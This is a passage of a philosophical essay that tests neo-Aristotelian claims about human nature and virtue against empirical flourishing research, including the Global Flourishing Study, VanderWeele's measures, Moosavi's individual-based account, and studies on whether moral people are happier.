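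In the human case, people disagree from the start about which things are good. A neo-Aristotelian who already counts health and friendship as goods may learn from a survey what supports them. But no survey will persuade Callicles that friendship matters more than power, because he would reject the outcome the researchers chose to measure.

### Affection and worship

Let's take two candidates through all the steps: "children need affection in order to live well as adults" and "humans worship together in order to live well".

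| Premise | Affection | Worship | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| General truth | Parents generally give their children affection | People generally worship together | Data, and a judgment about what is characteristic of humans |
| Association | People who recall a good relationship with their mother score 0.18 points higher | People who attended weekly at age 12 score 0.27 points higher | Data |
| Cause | Affection produces the difference | Worship produces the difference | Data, and assumptions about confounders and memory |
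| Outcome | A higher score means a better life | A higher score means a better life | Evaluative |
| Place in human life | Affection is good, and other good things in human life exist for its sake | Worship is good, and other good things in human life exist for its sake | Mainly evaluative |

The study measured affection less directly than the table suggests. It asked participants whether their relationship with each parent was very good, somewhat good, somewhat bad or very bad, not whether the parent was affectionate. The researchers merged the two good answers and the two bad ones, and 89% of participants recalled a good relationship with their mother and 80% with their father. A good relationship can be respectful and rather cool, so these answers are only a rough guide to affection.

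"Need" is a stronger word than "benefit from", and a difference of 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 10 looks small for something children need. The difference may be small partly because the regression also adjusts for feeling like an outsider in the family. An unloved child might well feel like an outsider, so the estimate for that variable may include some of the harm of being unloved.

Alternatively, children may need affection from somebody, though not necessarily from their mother. The published regression adds the differences for mothers (0.18) and fathers (0.12). If one loving parent is nearly enough, having none should be much worse than that sum suggests. Researchers could test this with the same data by looking separately at people who had a bad relationship with both parents.

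The evaluative premises about affection are easy to accept. Nearly everyone thinks affection between parents and children is good in itself. It also seems to fit properly among other goods, since a baby's smiling and crying plausibly exist partly to draw people close, and closeness helps the child learn and feel safe. Someone who accepts these premises can reasonably use better data to determine how much affection matters, and from whom.

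The data on worship are in some ways better. The question about age 12 is less open to biased memory, and the difference is larger.

But here the evaluative premises are in dispute. An atheist may accept that worship makes people happier and still think it rests on a mistake, so that a person who reasons well wouldn't do it. This is a serious objection for a neo-Aristotelian, who thinks humans characteristically live by practical reason. A believer may object too, since many believers worship because they think God deserves it, and would find it odd to say they do so in order to live well. Neither has any reason to change their mind if the figure turns out to be 0.40 or 0.10.

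It also isn't clear which part of attending religious services produces the benefit. People at a service worship, but they also sing, hear moral teaching, see friends and rest from work. If company accounted for the whole benefit, the human need would be for company, and worship would be one way of meeting it, just as an oak needs water and rain is the usual source. Researchers could investigate this by comparing religious services with other weekly gatherings, and the study includes a question about taking part in community groups. If worship had some benefit of its own, that would remove one objection to the judgment, though the atheist's would remain.

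The same kind of evidence supports the judgment about affection much better than the judgment about worship, even though the association with worship is larger. This is because people already agree that affection is good. As for the virtues, most people would probably agree that honesty is good, but Callicles would not, and the argument about justice was meant to answer him.

### Judging one person at a time

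So far we've looked for truths about humans in general that we could then use to judge individuals. Moosavi thinks the case of Hopper shows that this is the wrong order. She drops natural history and instead asks what would be true of this one animal under various conditions.

She builds it on Denis Walsh's account of purposes. Suppose you happen to walk through a market, notice some sweet lemons and buy them. On another day, you go to the market in order to buy sweet lemons. Both times, going to the market caused you to buy lemons. But on the second day, you would have asked for the lemons if the shop had kept them out of sight, and gone to another shop if it had stopped selling them. For Walsh, this pattern of adjusting to reach the same result lets a goal explain the means to it. The pattern doesn't require a mind, since the systems that keep our body temperature stable also show it.

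On Moosavi's account, a trait F is a natural good in an individual if and only if both of these hold:

1. If the individual had F, then F would be a means to some other natural good in that individual, and some further natural good in it would be a means to F.
2. These relations would hold independently of the good of anything else.

A tiger with an injured leg is still defective, because its muscles and bones tend toward running, and running would help it hunt. A tiger without wings isn't defective, because nothing in its body tends toward flight. Hopper's spine and hind limbs supported movement on two legs, so having two legs was good for Hopper, and four legs were no more a natural good for it than wings. An ordinary goat that has lost two legs is different, because the rest of its body is still that of a four-legged animal.

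Moosavi thinks the account would also help us think about disability. On the usual natural history, the judgment "humans have a sense of hearing" implies that every deaf person is defective in that respect. On her account, it's at least possible that someone who was born deaf, signs as a first language and is content with life has no natural defect.

This version also depends on judgments about value. A marble released anywhere in a bowl returns to the bottom, but it isn't failing at anything if you hold it near the rim. People can also pursue bad things persistently and flexibly, as when an addict whose dealer disappears soon finds another. The conditions therefore refer to other natural goods, some of which we still need to know in advance.

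The account raises problems for ethics. Moosavi notes that if a tiger lacked every part of the visual system that contributes to night vision, night vision wouldn't be a natural good in that tiger. By the same reasoning, if nothing in a thoroughly callous man tends toward concern for others, his callousness may not be a defect in him. A defender could reply that anybody who can reason has some tendency toward justice, but that is a strong claim, and Callicles would deny it. The second condition raises a similar problem. A bee's sting serves the hive, so a defender would have to count protecting the hive as a good in the bee's own life, and the good of other people as a good in a just person's life.

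Epidemiologists also work with counterfactuals, claims about what would have happened otherwise. They define the effect of affection on one person as the difference between the score that person would have with affection and the score they would have without it. Only one of these scores occurs, so nobody can observe the difference. Researchers therefore estimate an average effect over many people, and the Global Flourishing Study then averages the results across countries.

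An average effect doesn't determine what would happen to any one person. If an experience raises scores by 0.2 points on average, everybody may gain 0.2, or 60% of people may gain a full point while 40% lose one (0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2). Similarly, two-legged goats would do terribly in a survey of goats, but that result would be the wrong standard for Hopper, a two-legged goat.

Researchers can narrow the gap by estimating averages for smaller groups, such as women over 60 in Poland, but people in any group will still differ. Following one person for a long time would help more. Only five yearly surveys are planned, so the study will have at most five answers from each person to any question. Researchers also can't change an adult's childhood to test its effects.

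Other research might fit Moosavi's account better. If a child with cold parents turns to a grandmother, and then to a teacher when the grandmother dies, the child behaves like the shopper who looks for another source of lemons. Observers could record this persistence in a single child, but they would still have to judge that what the child is looking for is good.

### Where the data can change minds

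Evidence can overturn a claim that a species needs something. Foot allowed for this with the honeybee's waggle dance, which is believed to direct other bees to nectar. She thought that a bee that didn't dance would have no defect if it turned out that other bees didn't respond to the dance and that the dancer didn't need it for its own good either.

One natural-historical judgment about humans might be that children need parents who stay married. The regression showed little or no difference between adults whose parents divorced and those whose parents were married. But it holds constant people's relationships with each parent and their families' finances, so it leaves out any harm that divorce does by damaging these. It suggests that divorce makes little difference on average when both relationships stay good and the family can still manage. Growing up in a family that found it very difficult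 to get by is associated with a score 0.27 points lower than growing up in one that got by. Someone who believed that children need married parents has reason to believe instead that they need good relationships with their parents and enough money.

Evidence can also show what a need consists of. "Humans need other people" could mean that they need company, popularity or a trusting neighborhood. In *Longitudinal associations between domains of flourishing*, Chen, Weziak-Bialowolska and colleagues (2022) tested a longer, 40-question version of VanderWeele's questionnaire, covering the same six domains. They surveyed employees of a large American services organization in June 2018 and again in July 2019. When they entered the seven questions about social connection together, only one clearly predicted the overall score a year later: "I have enough people I feel comfortable asking for help at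 any time". Feeling connected to the broader community added nothing detectable. The association for having people to ask was small (0.06 standard deviations), but it makes the vague need more specific, in a way that fits Foot's emphasis on what people do for one another.

Chen and colleagues also studied how the domains depend on each other. They estimated how each domain in 2019 was associated with all six domains in 2018, adjusting for age, pay, religious attendance, volunteering, diagnosed illnesses and other factors. The table gives the results in standard deviations. Bold marks links between different domains that are statistically significant at the 5% level.

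| Domain in 2018 | Emotional health, 2019 | Physical health, 2019 | Meaning, 2019 | Character, 2019 | Social connection, 2019 | Financial security, 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional health | 0.51 | **0.08** | −0.01 | 0.01 | **0.07** | 0.00 |
| Physical health | **0.06** | 0.65 | **0.06** | **0.08** | 0.03 | −0.01 |
| Meaning | **0.10** | 0.02 | 0.60 | **0.14** | **0.12** | 0.01 |
| Character | −0.01 | −0.04 | −0.01 | 0.53 | −0.03 | −0.03 |
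| Social connection | **0.07** | 0.03 | **0.09** | −0.01 | 0.55 | **0.06** |
| Financial security | **0.08** | **0.08** | 0.04 | 0.05 | **0.06** | 0.78 |

The best predictor of a person's score in each domain is their score in that domain a year earlier. For example, people who were financially secure in 2018 were usually financially secure in 2019. The links between domains are much weaker, but 14 of the 30 are significant, when chance alone would produce one or two. In the only two that survive a strict correction for the number of tests, people who found more meaning in life in 2018 reported better character and closer social ties a year later.

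Meaning and social connection each predict the other at a later time, as do emotional and physical health. This bears on Moosavi's view that natural goods form cycles in which each is a means to another. She suggests that human virtues might form such a cycle without all of them having to promote survival. If having friends gives people a purpose, and having a purpose leads them to make friends, then friendship and purpose could be adjacent in such a cycle. The survey would provide the causal part of the claim, and most people would readily accept the premise that both are good.

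The study alone is too limited to establish the causal part. The organization invited 15,000 employees, 2,364 responded, and the analysis includes 1,209 of them, 84% of whom were women. A year is also a short time for a sense of purpose to affect somebody's health.

Character was the only domain that predicted no other domain a year later. Chen and colleagues suggest that people may be poor judges of their own character, that good character may mainly benefit others, and that adjusting for things like volunteering may have removed some of its effect. One of the seven character statements predicted more than the rest. People who agreed more strongly that they always act to promote good were doing slightly better in the other domains a year later.

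Chen and colleagues also distinguish three ways in which one domain can depend on another, and regression is suited to only some of them. Honesty may help people form good friendships, a causal link that shows up over time. Severe distress may stop a compassionate person from showing compassion, which is also causal but affects how the trait appears, not whether the person has it. Finally, one domain may be part of what it is for another to go well. Their example is a person whose purposes in life are immoral, who arguably isn't doing well in the domain of meaning, however strong that sense of purpose is. Such a person could honestly give the highest answer to every question about meaning in both 2018 and 2019, and further follow-up would not reveal the problem.

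## Do people of good character flourish more?

In Chen and colleagues' survey of American employees, character was the only domain that predicted no other domain a year later. That's awkward for anyone who thinks humans need the virtues as oaks need deep roots, because deep-rooted oaks usually do better than shallow-rooted ones. Whether good people do better than bad people also looks like something researchers could simply check. But neo-Aristotelians make two different claims here:

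- *The benefit claim:* being virtuous usually makes a person's life go better in other respects, such as health, happiness and friendship.
- *The constitutive claim:* being virtuous is part of what flourishing is, so nobody flourishes without it, however well the rest of their life is going.

Hursthouse defends the benefit claim by comparing virtue to a doctor's advice. Giving up smoking is the best bet for anyone who wants a long life, even though it doesn't guarantee one and some smokers reach 95. By the same reasoning, a single happy villain doesn't refute the benefit claim, though it would be hard to defend if villains were usually happier than other people. Happy villains don't count against the constitutive claim, which goes back to Aristotle, because it implies that they are happy without flourishing.

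### Character on both sides

The simplest test of the benefit claim, comparing people's answers to the two character questions with their flourishing scores, would not work because the scores include those answers. Answers and scores would rise together even if virtue benefited no one.

We can work out how much. Suppose that the answers to all twelve questions are unrelated to one another and each has a variance of 1. The two character answers add up to a number with a variance of 2, and all twelve add up to a number with a variance of 12. The two sums have only the character answers in common, so their covariance is 2, and their correlation is:

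2 / √(2 × 12) = 2 / √24 ≈ 0.41

Psychologists would usually call a correlation of 0.41 fairly strong, but this one comes entirely from counting the same answers twice. Someone who raises both character answers from 4 to 10 adds a full point to their flourishing score, even if nothing else in their life has changed. That is more than the gap between people who attend religious services most often and people who never attend.

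To compare character with the rest of flourishing, researchers can leave the character questions out of the score. Zambelli and colleagues published the correlations among all twelve answers in the first wave of the Global Flourishing Study. If we assume that the answers vary equally, the two character questions together correlate at 0.68 with the full score and at 0.53 with the other ten questions.

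A correlation of 0.53 is still high, but it doesn't establish that good character benefits the people who have it. Each person gave all twelve answers in one sitting, and anyone who habitually picks high numbers will score higher on both measures.

With the other ten answers held constant, the two character questions had almost no link with life satisfaction (−0.008 and 0.012). But both were linked to understanding one's purpose in life (0.15 and 0.12), and meaning was in turn linked to satisfaction. Perhaps doing good gives people a purpose, which makes their lives more satisfying. But people with a purpose may also find it easier to do good, and a single survey isn't enough to tell these explanations apart.

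### Would a good person answer 10?

Leaving character out of the score doesn't help if the character questions measure character poorly. For example, an honest person rating the statement "I always act to promote good" will remember a few times they looked the other way, and might answer 7. Someone who never examines their own conduct could answer 10. So honesty can lower a person's answer even though it is part of good character.

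The other question, about giving up some happiness now for greater happiness later, doesn't mention other people. An embezzler who lives modestly for ten years to avoid suspicion could truthfully answer 10. So could a miser who never enjoys anything, although Aristotle thought temperance meant enjoying pleasures in the right measure.

*Being good to look good* argues that self-reported moral character also partly reflects a desire to appear good. It found that, among people who care a lot about their reputation, those who reported a strong moral character were more likely to judge others harshly while playing down their own wrongdoing.

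Self-ratings of character do carry some information, however. *Agreement on the perception of moral character* found that people agree to some extent with their acquaintances about their own character. Pringle, Sun and Carlson (2024), in *What is the moral person like?*, studied two samples totaling 458 people and separated the views of a person's character that the person and their acquaintances shared from those only one side held. People whose good character both sides recognized gave away more money in a laboratory game, and others respected them more. People who thought better of their own character than others did tended to endorse moral principles more strongly.

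These doubts affect some otherwise useful longitudinal research. Dorota Wȩziak-Białowolska told the Harvard Gazette (2022) that she and her colleagues had asked people to rate themselves on five aspects of character, using the same statement about promoting good for one of them. BioEdge's *Be good for goodness’ sake* reports that people who lived by a moral compass had substantially lower odds of depression, and that people who did good at their own expense later rated their mental and physical health higher.

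Character isn't part of these outcomes, so this evidence avoids the double counting. But depression often makes people think badly of themselves, so a low opinion of one's own character might be an early symptom.

### Asking people who know them

Sun, Wu and Goodwin (2025), in *Are moral people happier?*, dealt with both problems by having participants report their own well-being and people who knew them rate their character. In Psyche's *Are morally good people any happier or sadder than others*, Jessie Sun explains that the researchers first asked Americans which personality traits mattered most to morality. The top answers were compassion, respectfulness, honesty, fairness, loyalty and dependability.

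| Whose well-being | Who rated their character |
|---|---|
| 221 and 286 American undergraduates, in two samples | Friends, relatives and romantic partners |
| 711 Chinese employees | Coworkers in the same small teams |
| 281 Americans whom acquaintances had nominated as among the most moral, least moral or morally average people they knew | The nominators, and then contacts whom the nominees named |

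People with better moral reputations generally reported greater well-being and more meaning in life. The pattern mostly held when the researchers adjusted for religiosity, other demographic characteristics and how much the raters liked the person. Kindness and integrity had about equally strong associations with well-being. The results were weakest among the students, where the link with happiness appeared in only one of the two samples.

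This is much better evidence for the benefit claim than any correlation with the flourishing score, though it isn't free of bias. Yang found that children as young as four judge bad characters in a story to be less happy than good ones, even when both feel equally good. If people infer happiness from goodness, they may also do the reverse and overrate a cheerful friend's virtue. Adjusting for liking probably removes some but not all of this effect.

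Callicles would raise a different objection, that the researchers measured traits people already admire, and a society tends to be pleasant for those who have the traits it admires. In a city that admired ruthlessness, ruthless people might have the good reputations and the loyal friends. Sun suspects that moral people may be happier partly because others like and respect them more, and Callicles could accept that explanation without changing his mind about justice. But moral people were still doing better after the adjustment for liking, which counts somewhat against him. A stronger test would study people who are honest where honesty makes them unpopular.

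Sun also says that these studies can't show whether virtue causes well-being. Unhappy people may be too preoccupied with their own troubles to think much about others.

### Patience in a traffic jam

It is hard to test whether some virtues, such as patience, benefit the people who have them, because people exercise them mainly when something has gone wrong. Suppose a father usually rates his mood at 7. When he is stuck in traffic with a screaming toddler, it falls to 5 if he stays patient and to 3 if he loses his temper. A researcher who compared his patient moments with the rest of his week might conclude that patience lowers his mood, when it actually keeps his mood two points higher than losing his temper would.

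*Is Virtue Good for You?* (2025), by Michael Prinzing and colleagues, examined compassion, patience and self-control in 43,164 moments from the lives of 1,218 people. Adolescents answered questions at random times of day, and American adults reconstructed the previous day. Situations that called for these virtues were unpleasant.

Among the adolescents, all three virtues were associated with higher well-being. The adults found life more meaningful if they were generally more virtuous, and also in moments when they were more virtuous than usual. Their results for pleasant and unpleasant feelings were less clear. The researchers conclude that these virtues seem to help people cope.

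The big advantage of comparing a person with themself is that a sunny temperament or a happy childhood can't explain why the same man is more patient on Tuesday than on Monday. But a good night's sleep could explain why he was more patient on Tuesday and enjoyed the day more. Prinzing (2026), in *Aristotle was right*, acknowledges that some other factor could be at work, that well-being might make people more virtuous, or that each might promote the other in a "virtuous cycle".

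Taher et al. (2025) describe earlier findings on moral engagement as conflicting, with some studies linking it to higher well-being and others to lower well-being.

### Changing character on purpose

Randomly assigning people to become more virtuous would let researchers rule out temperament, upbringing and reverse causation as explanations for a link between character and flourishing. Researchers have tried this to a limited extent. VanderWeele (2023), in *A Critical Look at Flourishing*, reports that programs tested in randomized trials have increased compassion, gratitude, patience, forgiveness and perseverance, and that such programs can also reduce anxiety and depression and improve psychological well-being, sleep, self-rated health and test scores.

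Randomization shows that a program works, but not that it works by improving character. In a gratitude exercise, people think about the good things in their lives, which might cheer them up for an evening even if they are no more grateful a month later.

Forgiveness also involves a milder version of the double counting. Letting go of resentment is a large part of forgiving, and resentment is itself a form of distress, so we would expect people who have learned to forgive to report less distress.

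Forgiveness is probably the virtue with the best evidence, because several kinds of study have found similar benefits. *Longitudinal associations of dispositional forgivingness with multidimensional well-being* reports that the psychological benefits found in surveys tend to appear in experiments too. It also describes an earlier study that followed young adult children of American nurses for three to six years. More forgiving people did better on 11 of 25 outcomes, and the associations were stronger for outcomes like depression and life satisfaction than for physical health.

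VanderWeele's list of successful programs includes none for justice or honesty. The claim that virtue benefits the person who has it is most doubtful for these two, because an honest person sometimes has to give up money or a job. We couldn't learn from even an excellent forgiveness program whether an employee who reports the boss's fraud is better off for it.

### Hurt children and helpful adults

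The Global Flourishing Study also asked people whether, in the past month, they had volunteered for an organization, given money to charity or helped a stranger. Nakamura, Woodberry and colleagues related the answers to childhood experiences in *Childhood predictors of volunteering across 22 countries in the Global Flourishing Study* (2025) and its companion paper, *Childhood predictors of charitable giving and helping across 22 countries* (2025). The table shows their results as risk ratios in three columns, next to the differences in flourishing score from VanderWeele and colleagues. A risk ratio of 1.16 means that a person was 16% more likely to have done the activity in that column.

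| Childhood experience | Flourishing score | Volunteered | Gave to charity | Helped a stranger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical or sexual abuse | −0.34 | 1.16 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| Feeling like an outsider in the family | −0.26 | 1.17 | 1.11 | 1.08 |
| Religious services at least weekly at age 12 | +0.27 | 1.61 | 1.33 | 1.19 |

About 23% of participants had volunteered, so a ratio of 1.16 means a rise from roughly 22% to 26%. The association between abuse and helping others is therefore modest but quite consistent. There was evidence in 14 countries that people who had suffered abuse were more likely to help strangers, and little evidence of the opposite in any country. Japan had the largest differences, with increases of 57% to 59% for all three kinds of conduct.

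Nakamura and colleagues offer several explanations. Suffering may make people more compassionate, which psychologists call altruism born of suffering, or people who lacked support at home may volunteer to find company. People may also misremember their childhoods.

This is a puzzle for the claim that doing good benefits the person who does it, since the group that does more good has lower scores. It doesn't show that helping makes people worse off, though. If abuse both lowers people's scores and makes them more helpful, it will make helpfulness look less beneficial than it is. Childhood religion has the opposite effect. People who attended weekly services as children help more and score higher as adults, so a researcher who ignored religion could credit helpfulness with benefits that come from a religious upbringing. Confounders can therefore hide a real benefit of virtue as well as create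 a false one, and we can't tell in advance which effect will be larger.

The results also show that people can do well on one measure of character and badly on another. VanderWeele and colleagues report that abuse tended to go with less gratitude, less love and care shown to others, and less willingness to put off happiness, one of the two character questions. The same people therefore look better than average in their conduct towards strangers but worse in some of their descriptions of themselves.

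Conduct is also an imperfect measure of character. Women were 13% less likely than men to have volunteered, and Nakamura and colleagues suggest that unpaid work at home may leave them less time. A woman who spent the month nursing her dying mother might answer "no" to all three questions. Few Aristotelians would call a man generous if he volunteered only to impress his neighbors, but he could still answer "yes" to the question about volunteering.

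### The contented wrongdoer and the farm boy

The benefit claim can accommodate VanderWeele's contented mafia boss as long as he is an exception. Sun and colleagues' third study suggests that he may be, since people's least moral acquaintances were generally less happy. But these acquaintances had agreed to answer a questionnaire, and they were probably people like selfish colleagues and unreliable cousins. Callicles had in mind men powerful enough to take what they wanted, and hardly any survey will include enough of them to compare.

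For the constitutive claim, the question is whether the mafia boss would be flourishing if he really were content all his life. Ordinary opinion seems to agree with Aristotle, as Yang's children suggest, but people may think that a bad man can't be living well however he feels, or they may doubt that he feels as good as the story says. Prinzing and Fredrickson (2022), in *No Peace for the Wicked?*, ran three experiments with 1,185 people and found that moral evaluations also affect which feelings and attitudes people attribute to someone. They explain this by saying that people usually think immorality disturbs inner harmony. If so, many people who deny that the mafia boss is happy are guessing about his psychology, perhaps wrongly, and haven't committed themselves to the constitutive claim.

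The virtuous person who suffers is the harder case. Foot's farm boy died because his virtues led him to refuse to join the SS. On the benefit claim, he was extremely unlucky, like the jogger who dies young. On the constitutive claim, he had one essential part of flourishing and lost the rest. Aristotle thought great misfortune could keep a virtuous person from flourishing but never make them wholly miserable.

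The philosopher Susan Wolf described a less dramatic case, a "moral saint" who devotes all his time to helping others and leads a barren life. Sun and colleagues found no sign that the most moral people were less happy, but this may not hold for Wolf's saints, because the most moral person somebody knows is more likely to be a kind relative.

Surveys also average over the circumstances in which people live. In a peaceful country with honest courts, being trustworthy seldom requires much sacrifice, so a positive correlation there wouldn't show that virtue gave people the best chance of a good life in Germany in 1943. A correlation near zero wouldn't refute the constitutive claim that virtue is part of flourishing, just as health would still be part of a good life if healthy people had no more friends than anyone else.

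A negative correlation between good character and flourishing would be a bigger problem for some neo-Aristotelians than for others. Hursthouse thinks that being good and living happily go together, so she would have to explain the correlation or give up part of her view. Foot wouldn't have to, because she thinks a trait can be naturally good for what it does for others, as a bee's sting is.

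## Do the measures presuppose the values they are meant to support?

Before Hursthouse or Foot could explain a negative correlation between good character and flourishing, someone would have to decide what counts as flourishing. In the Harvard group's research, VanderWeele has largely made that decision, and he acknowledges that it involves judgments about what is good in a human life. So the measures presuppose values. How much this matters depends on what those judgments are and what someone wants to conclude from the results.

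### Where the judgments enter

Like VanderWeele's definition of flourishing, the group's definitions of the domains rely on the word "good" without explaining it. The group defines physical well-being, for example, as a state in which all aspects of a person's physical life are good. VanderWeele and colleagues accept that cultures understand "good" differently, and they start from what the cultures have in common.

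On its own, the definition of flourishing is almost neutral. A hedonist could accept it, and so could a monk or Callicles, because each of them thinks a flourishing life is good in every respect. They would start to disagree when researchers turned the definition into a score, which required several more decisions:

| Decision | What the researchers chose | What they could have chosen |
|---|---|---|
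| Which areas of life to cover | Happiness, health, meaning, character and relationships | Freedom, knowledge, spiritual life or having children |
| What to ask about each area | Mostly how satisfied, content or worried people are | Illnesses, income or what friends do for one another |
| Who decides what "good" means in "I always act to promote good" | Each respondent | The researchers, by asking about kept promises or returned wallets |
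| How much each question counts | All the same | More for whatever matters most |
| How to combine the answers | An average | A minimum that every domain has to reach |
| Whether money counts | Scores with it and without it | Only one of the two |

A man who believes that honor obliges him to avenge his brother could truthfully answer 10 to the statement about promoting good. The researchers included good character in the score but let him define it. So a flourishing score combines the researchers' values with the respondent's.

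The other character statement is about giving up happiness for greater happiness later. It doesn't fit a nurse who gives up happiness for her patients and expects none in return, though few people would think less of her for that. The money questions are about worry, so a monk with a vow of poverty could answer 10 to both, while a rich man who lies awake thinking about the stock market might answer 2.

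Equal weights give odd results near the end of life. Someone who is dying may grow closer to their family and find more meaning than ever, but if they answer 0 on both health questions, they can score at most 8 on the ten-question version. VanderWeele and his colleagues have adapted the questionnaire for people in this position. That seems sensible, but they had to decide for themselves what matters in a dying person's life.

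### Israel, Mexico and money

Scholars disagree about whether money is part of well-being or only helps to produce it. VanderWeele and colleagues take no definitive position, and publish country averages with and without the money questions. The table gives both for six countries. The middle column, the average for the money questions, is calculated as six times the score with money minus five times the score without it.

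| Country | Score without money | Average on the money questions | Score with money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mexico | 8.19 (2nd) | 4.9 | 7.64 (4th) |
| Israel | 8.00 (4th) | 7.2 | 7.87 (2nd) |
| Brazil | 7.63 (9th) | 4.0 | 7.02 (15th) |
| India | 7.43 (12th) | 4.1 | 6.87 (19th) |
| Hong Kong | 7.17 (16th) | 6.9 | 7.12 (11th) |
| Sweden | 7.04 (18th) | 7.4 | 7.10 (13th) |

Between the two versions, Brazil drops six places and Hong Kong rises five because of a decision about what to count, not because anyone's answers changed.

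The rankings also depend on how much weight money gets. Israel passes Mexico once money makes up more than about 7.5% of the score, and Hong Kong passes Brazil at about 14%. Money makes up 17% of the twelve-question version because VanderWeele chose two questions for each domain. If he had chosen a single money question with the same average, money would make up 9%, and Brazil would still be ahead of Hong Kong.

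Even if people in every country used the scale identically, no survey could show whether Israel or Mexico should come first, because that depends on whether money is part of living well.

Blanchflower, who criticized the group's publications, would probably worry less about the list of domains. According to VanderWeele and colleagues, he assumes that many of the questions measure a single underlying well-being variable. If he were right, any sensible list would rank people and countries in nearly the same order. VanderWeele and colleagues strongly disagree, and Brazil's fall from 9th to 15th is some evidence for their view.

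Other researchers' criteria can give quite different results. *Understanding psychological flourishing across the lifespan*, a review, cites a finding that fewer than 20% of adults in high-income countries, and as few as 5% to 10% in low-income settings, meet the criteria for flourishing. In the Global Flourishing Study, Nigeria and Kenya have higher average scores than Sweden. The two results don't strictly conflict, because the Global Flourishing Study includes no low-income countries and averages scores instead of counting the people above a threshold. But a reader who knew only one of them could easily misunderstand how wealth and flourishing are related.

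### VanderWeele's account of the person

In *Flourishing / Public Health*, VanderWeele agrees that the empirical sciences can't set the definition of flourishing, but argues that they help fill in its content. Health may belong in the definition, for example, but we need anatomy and physiology to know what a healthy body is. Good relationships belong there too, but we can't fully understand what love requires in a marriage or in raising a child without knowing how such relationships go in practice.

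This is close to the role Moosavi gives science, which is to supply details for natural-historical judgments. The twelve questions don't help much with this, though. They show how content people are with their friendships, but not what a good friendship consists of. VanderWeele himself suspects that the empirical sciences aren't yet well equipped for this work.

He derives the domains from a description of human beings, which will appeal to a neo-Aristotelian, but he could have chosen differently at every step from a human characteristic to a domain.

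Doing well as a rational being could mean knowing a lot or having sound judgment as easily as finding meaning in life. Someone devoted to a conspiracy theory may understand his purpose in life clearly but reason badly. Similarly, doing well as a being with feelings could mean feeling what the situation calls for. VanderWeele points out in *Flourishing and the scope of medicine and public health* (2024) that a bereaved person's low mood may be reasonable and normal, with nothing wrong with their brain. A widow who, a month after the funeral, rates her happiness at 2 may be responding as she should, but her score still falls.

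VanderWeele's description of human nature is selective. Humans also play, make music and compete for rank, but he doesn't count these among the essential characteristics. He and his colleagues divide mental life into emotions, intellect and will partly because the division is traditional, and they say there is no unique way to divide up well-being. The argument from human nature therefore gives good support to including health and relationships, which would appear on almost any list, but weaker support to this exact set of domains.

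VanderWeele gives character a special position on the list. He thinks that because humans are free, rational and relational, they flourish only if they use their freedom, intellect and relationships to promote the good of others. Besides the contented mafia boss, he cites Hitler, who may have had a strong sense of purpose but wasn't flourishing, because the purpose was evil.

VanderWeele also compares two people who have done something evil, one who is happy and one who is sad and regrets it. He thinks the second is flourishing more. If they answered every question alike except that the happy one gave 9 to both happiness questions and the sad one gave 3, the sad one would score 1.2 points lower on the ten-question version.

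Some people's scores fall because they accept suffering to help others. VanderWeele argues that contributing to a community is part of a person's own flourishing, and that the twelve questions don't cover it. This is a fair reply, because he has never claimed that the questionnaire covers everything. But when his account of human good and the score conflict, he trusts the account, so the score can't be much of a check on it.

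A formula could follow VanderWeele's view of character more closely than an average does. A mafia boss who answered honestly might give 9 to the eight other questions and 1 to the two about character, for an average of 7.4. If researchers multiplied his average on the other questions by his character score as a fraction of ten, he would get 9 × 0.1 = 0.9, which is closer to what VanderWeele thinks of him. But this score would be even worse evidence that virtue benefits people, because the character score would now affect the value of every other answer. In general, a measure gives less support to the claim that virtue is part of flourishing when its scoring relies more heavily on that claim.

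### Does theology shape the measure?

The anthropologist Sarah Willen and her colleagues think the group's values are more specific than a general account of human nature suggests. In their first critique, *Rethinking flourishing* (Willen, Williamson and colleagues, 2022), they argued that leading researchers pay too little attention to how inequality damages health. They also interviewed 167 people in Cleveland, Ohio, whose everyday understanding of flourishing differed in important ways from the scholarly accounts.

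The Harvard group accepted much of this. In *Flourishing in critical dialogue*, VanderWeele, Case and colleagues (2023) fully agreed that the field needs more qualitative work and more attention to culture, power and justice. In a separate summary of the exchange, VanderWeele conceded that Western perspectives had undoubtedly shaped the Global Flourishing Study's questions, even though the researchers consulted scholars on several continents. He gave balance and harmony as examples of goods that may get more attention in the East.

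VanderWeele thinks researchers should keep studying character but handle the subject more sensitively. Critics worry that talk of virtue is paternalistic, that ideas of good character are relative to a culture, and that poor people will get the blame for their own misfortunes. VanderWeele cites research that found that people in many cultures value courage, justice, humanity, temperance, wisdom and transcendence, and argues that if we asked who wanted to be cowardly, foolish and unjust, we would get "very few takers".

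That is probably true, but it establishes less than it seems to. Philosophers call words like "cowardly" and "unjust" thick concepts because they both describe and evaluate. Hardly anyone would use such a word for the person they want to be. Callicles, in Plato's *Gorgias*, wouldn't say that he wants to be unjust, but that it is just by nature for the strong to take more. People can agree that justice is good and disagree completely about which actions are just, and the argument about how humans live is supposed to settle that disagreement too.

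In *Who gets to define flourishing?* (2025), Willen, Williamson and Walsh argue that normative religious commitments inform the program's measures, and that if such commitments shape how researchers define and measure a concept, they will inevitably influence the findings and policy recommendations too.

VanderWeele's writing supports part of the charge. In *Flourishing / Public Health* he says he wants as broad a consensus as possible, one that "arises out of a Christian vision" and resists reducing well-being to wealth and health. He says this partly motivated the program's approach to measurement. He also wrote *A Theology of Health* (University of Notre Dame Press, 2024), according to a review in *Flourishing 4.0*.

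A Christian motive doesn't make a measure wrong. An atheist can value friendship, for other reasons, just as much as someone who values it because of the Gospels. A better test is whether people who reject Christianity have reason to reject any of the questions, and for most of the questions it's hard to see why they would. None of the twelve mentions God or worship, and VanderWeele left out spiritual well-being even though he thinks it is valuable in itself.

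The influence is easier to see in what the researchers count as an outcome. People who attend religious services do better on most of the study's measures, but their advantage is smaller for depression and anxiety and absent for pain and suffering. A researcher who thought living well mainly meant avoiding distress would therefore report a smaller advantage for religion from the same data. Willen and colleagues are right that values affect the findings here, but those values needn't be theological, since many atheists also think that meaning and friendship matter as much as freedom from anxiety.

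Policy is more difficult. VanderWeele and colleagues ask whether modern societies have neglected, or even suppressed, "powerful spiritual pathways to flourishing". In his introduction to the framework, VanderWeele lists family, work, education and religious community as four pathways that policy could support. According to the John Templeton Foundation's *How to Measure a Life Well Lived*, he has also described the findings on religion as "in some sense an invitation" to people who already identify with a tradition. Atheists can ignore an invitation, but a government program to support religious communities places demands on them. Its supporters would owe atheists a better reason than higher average scores on questions that the atheists didn't choose.

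### Does it matter that everybody wants these things?

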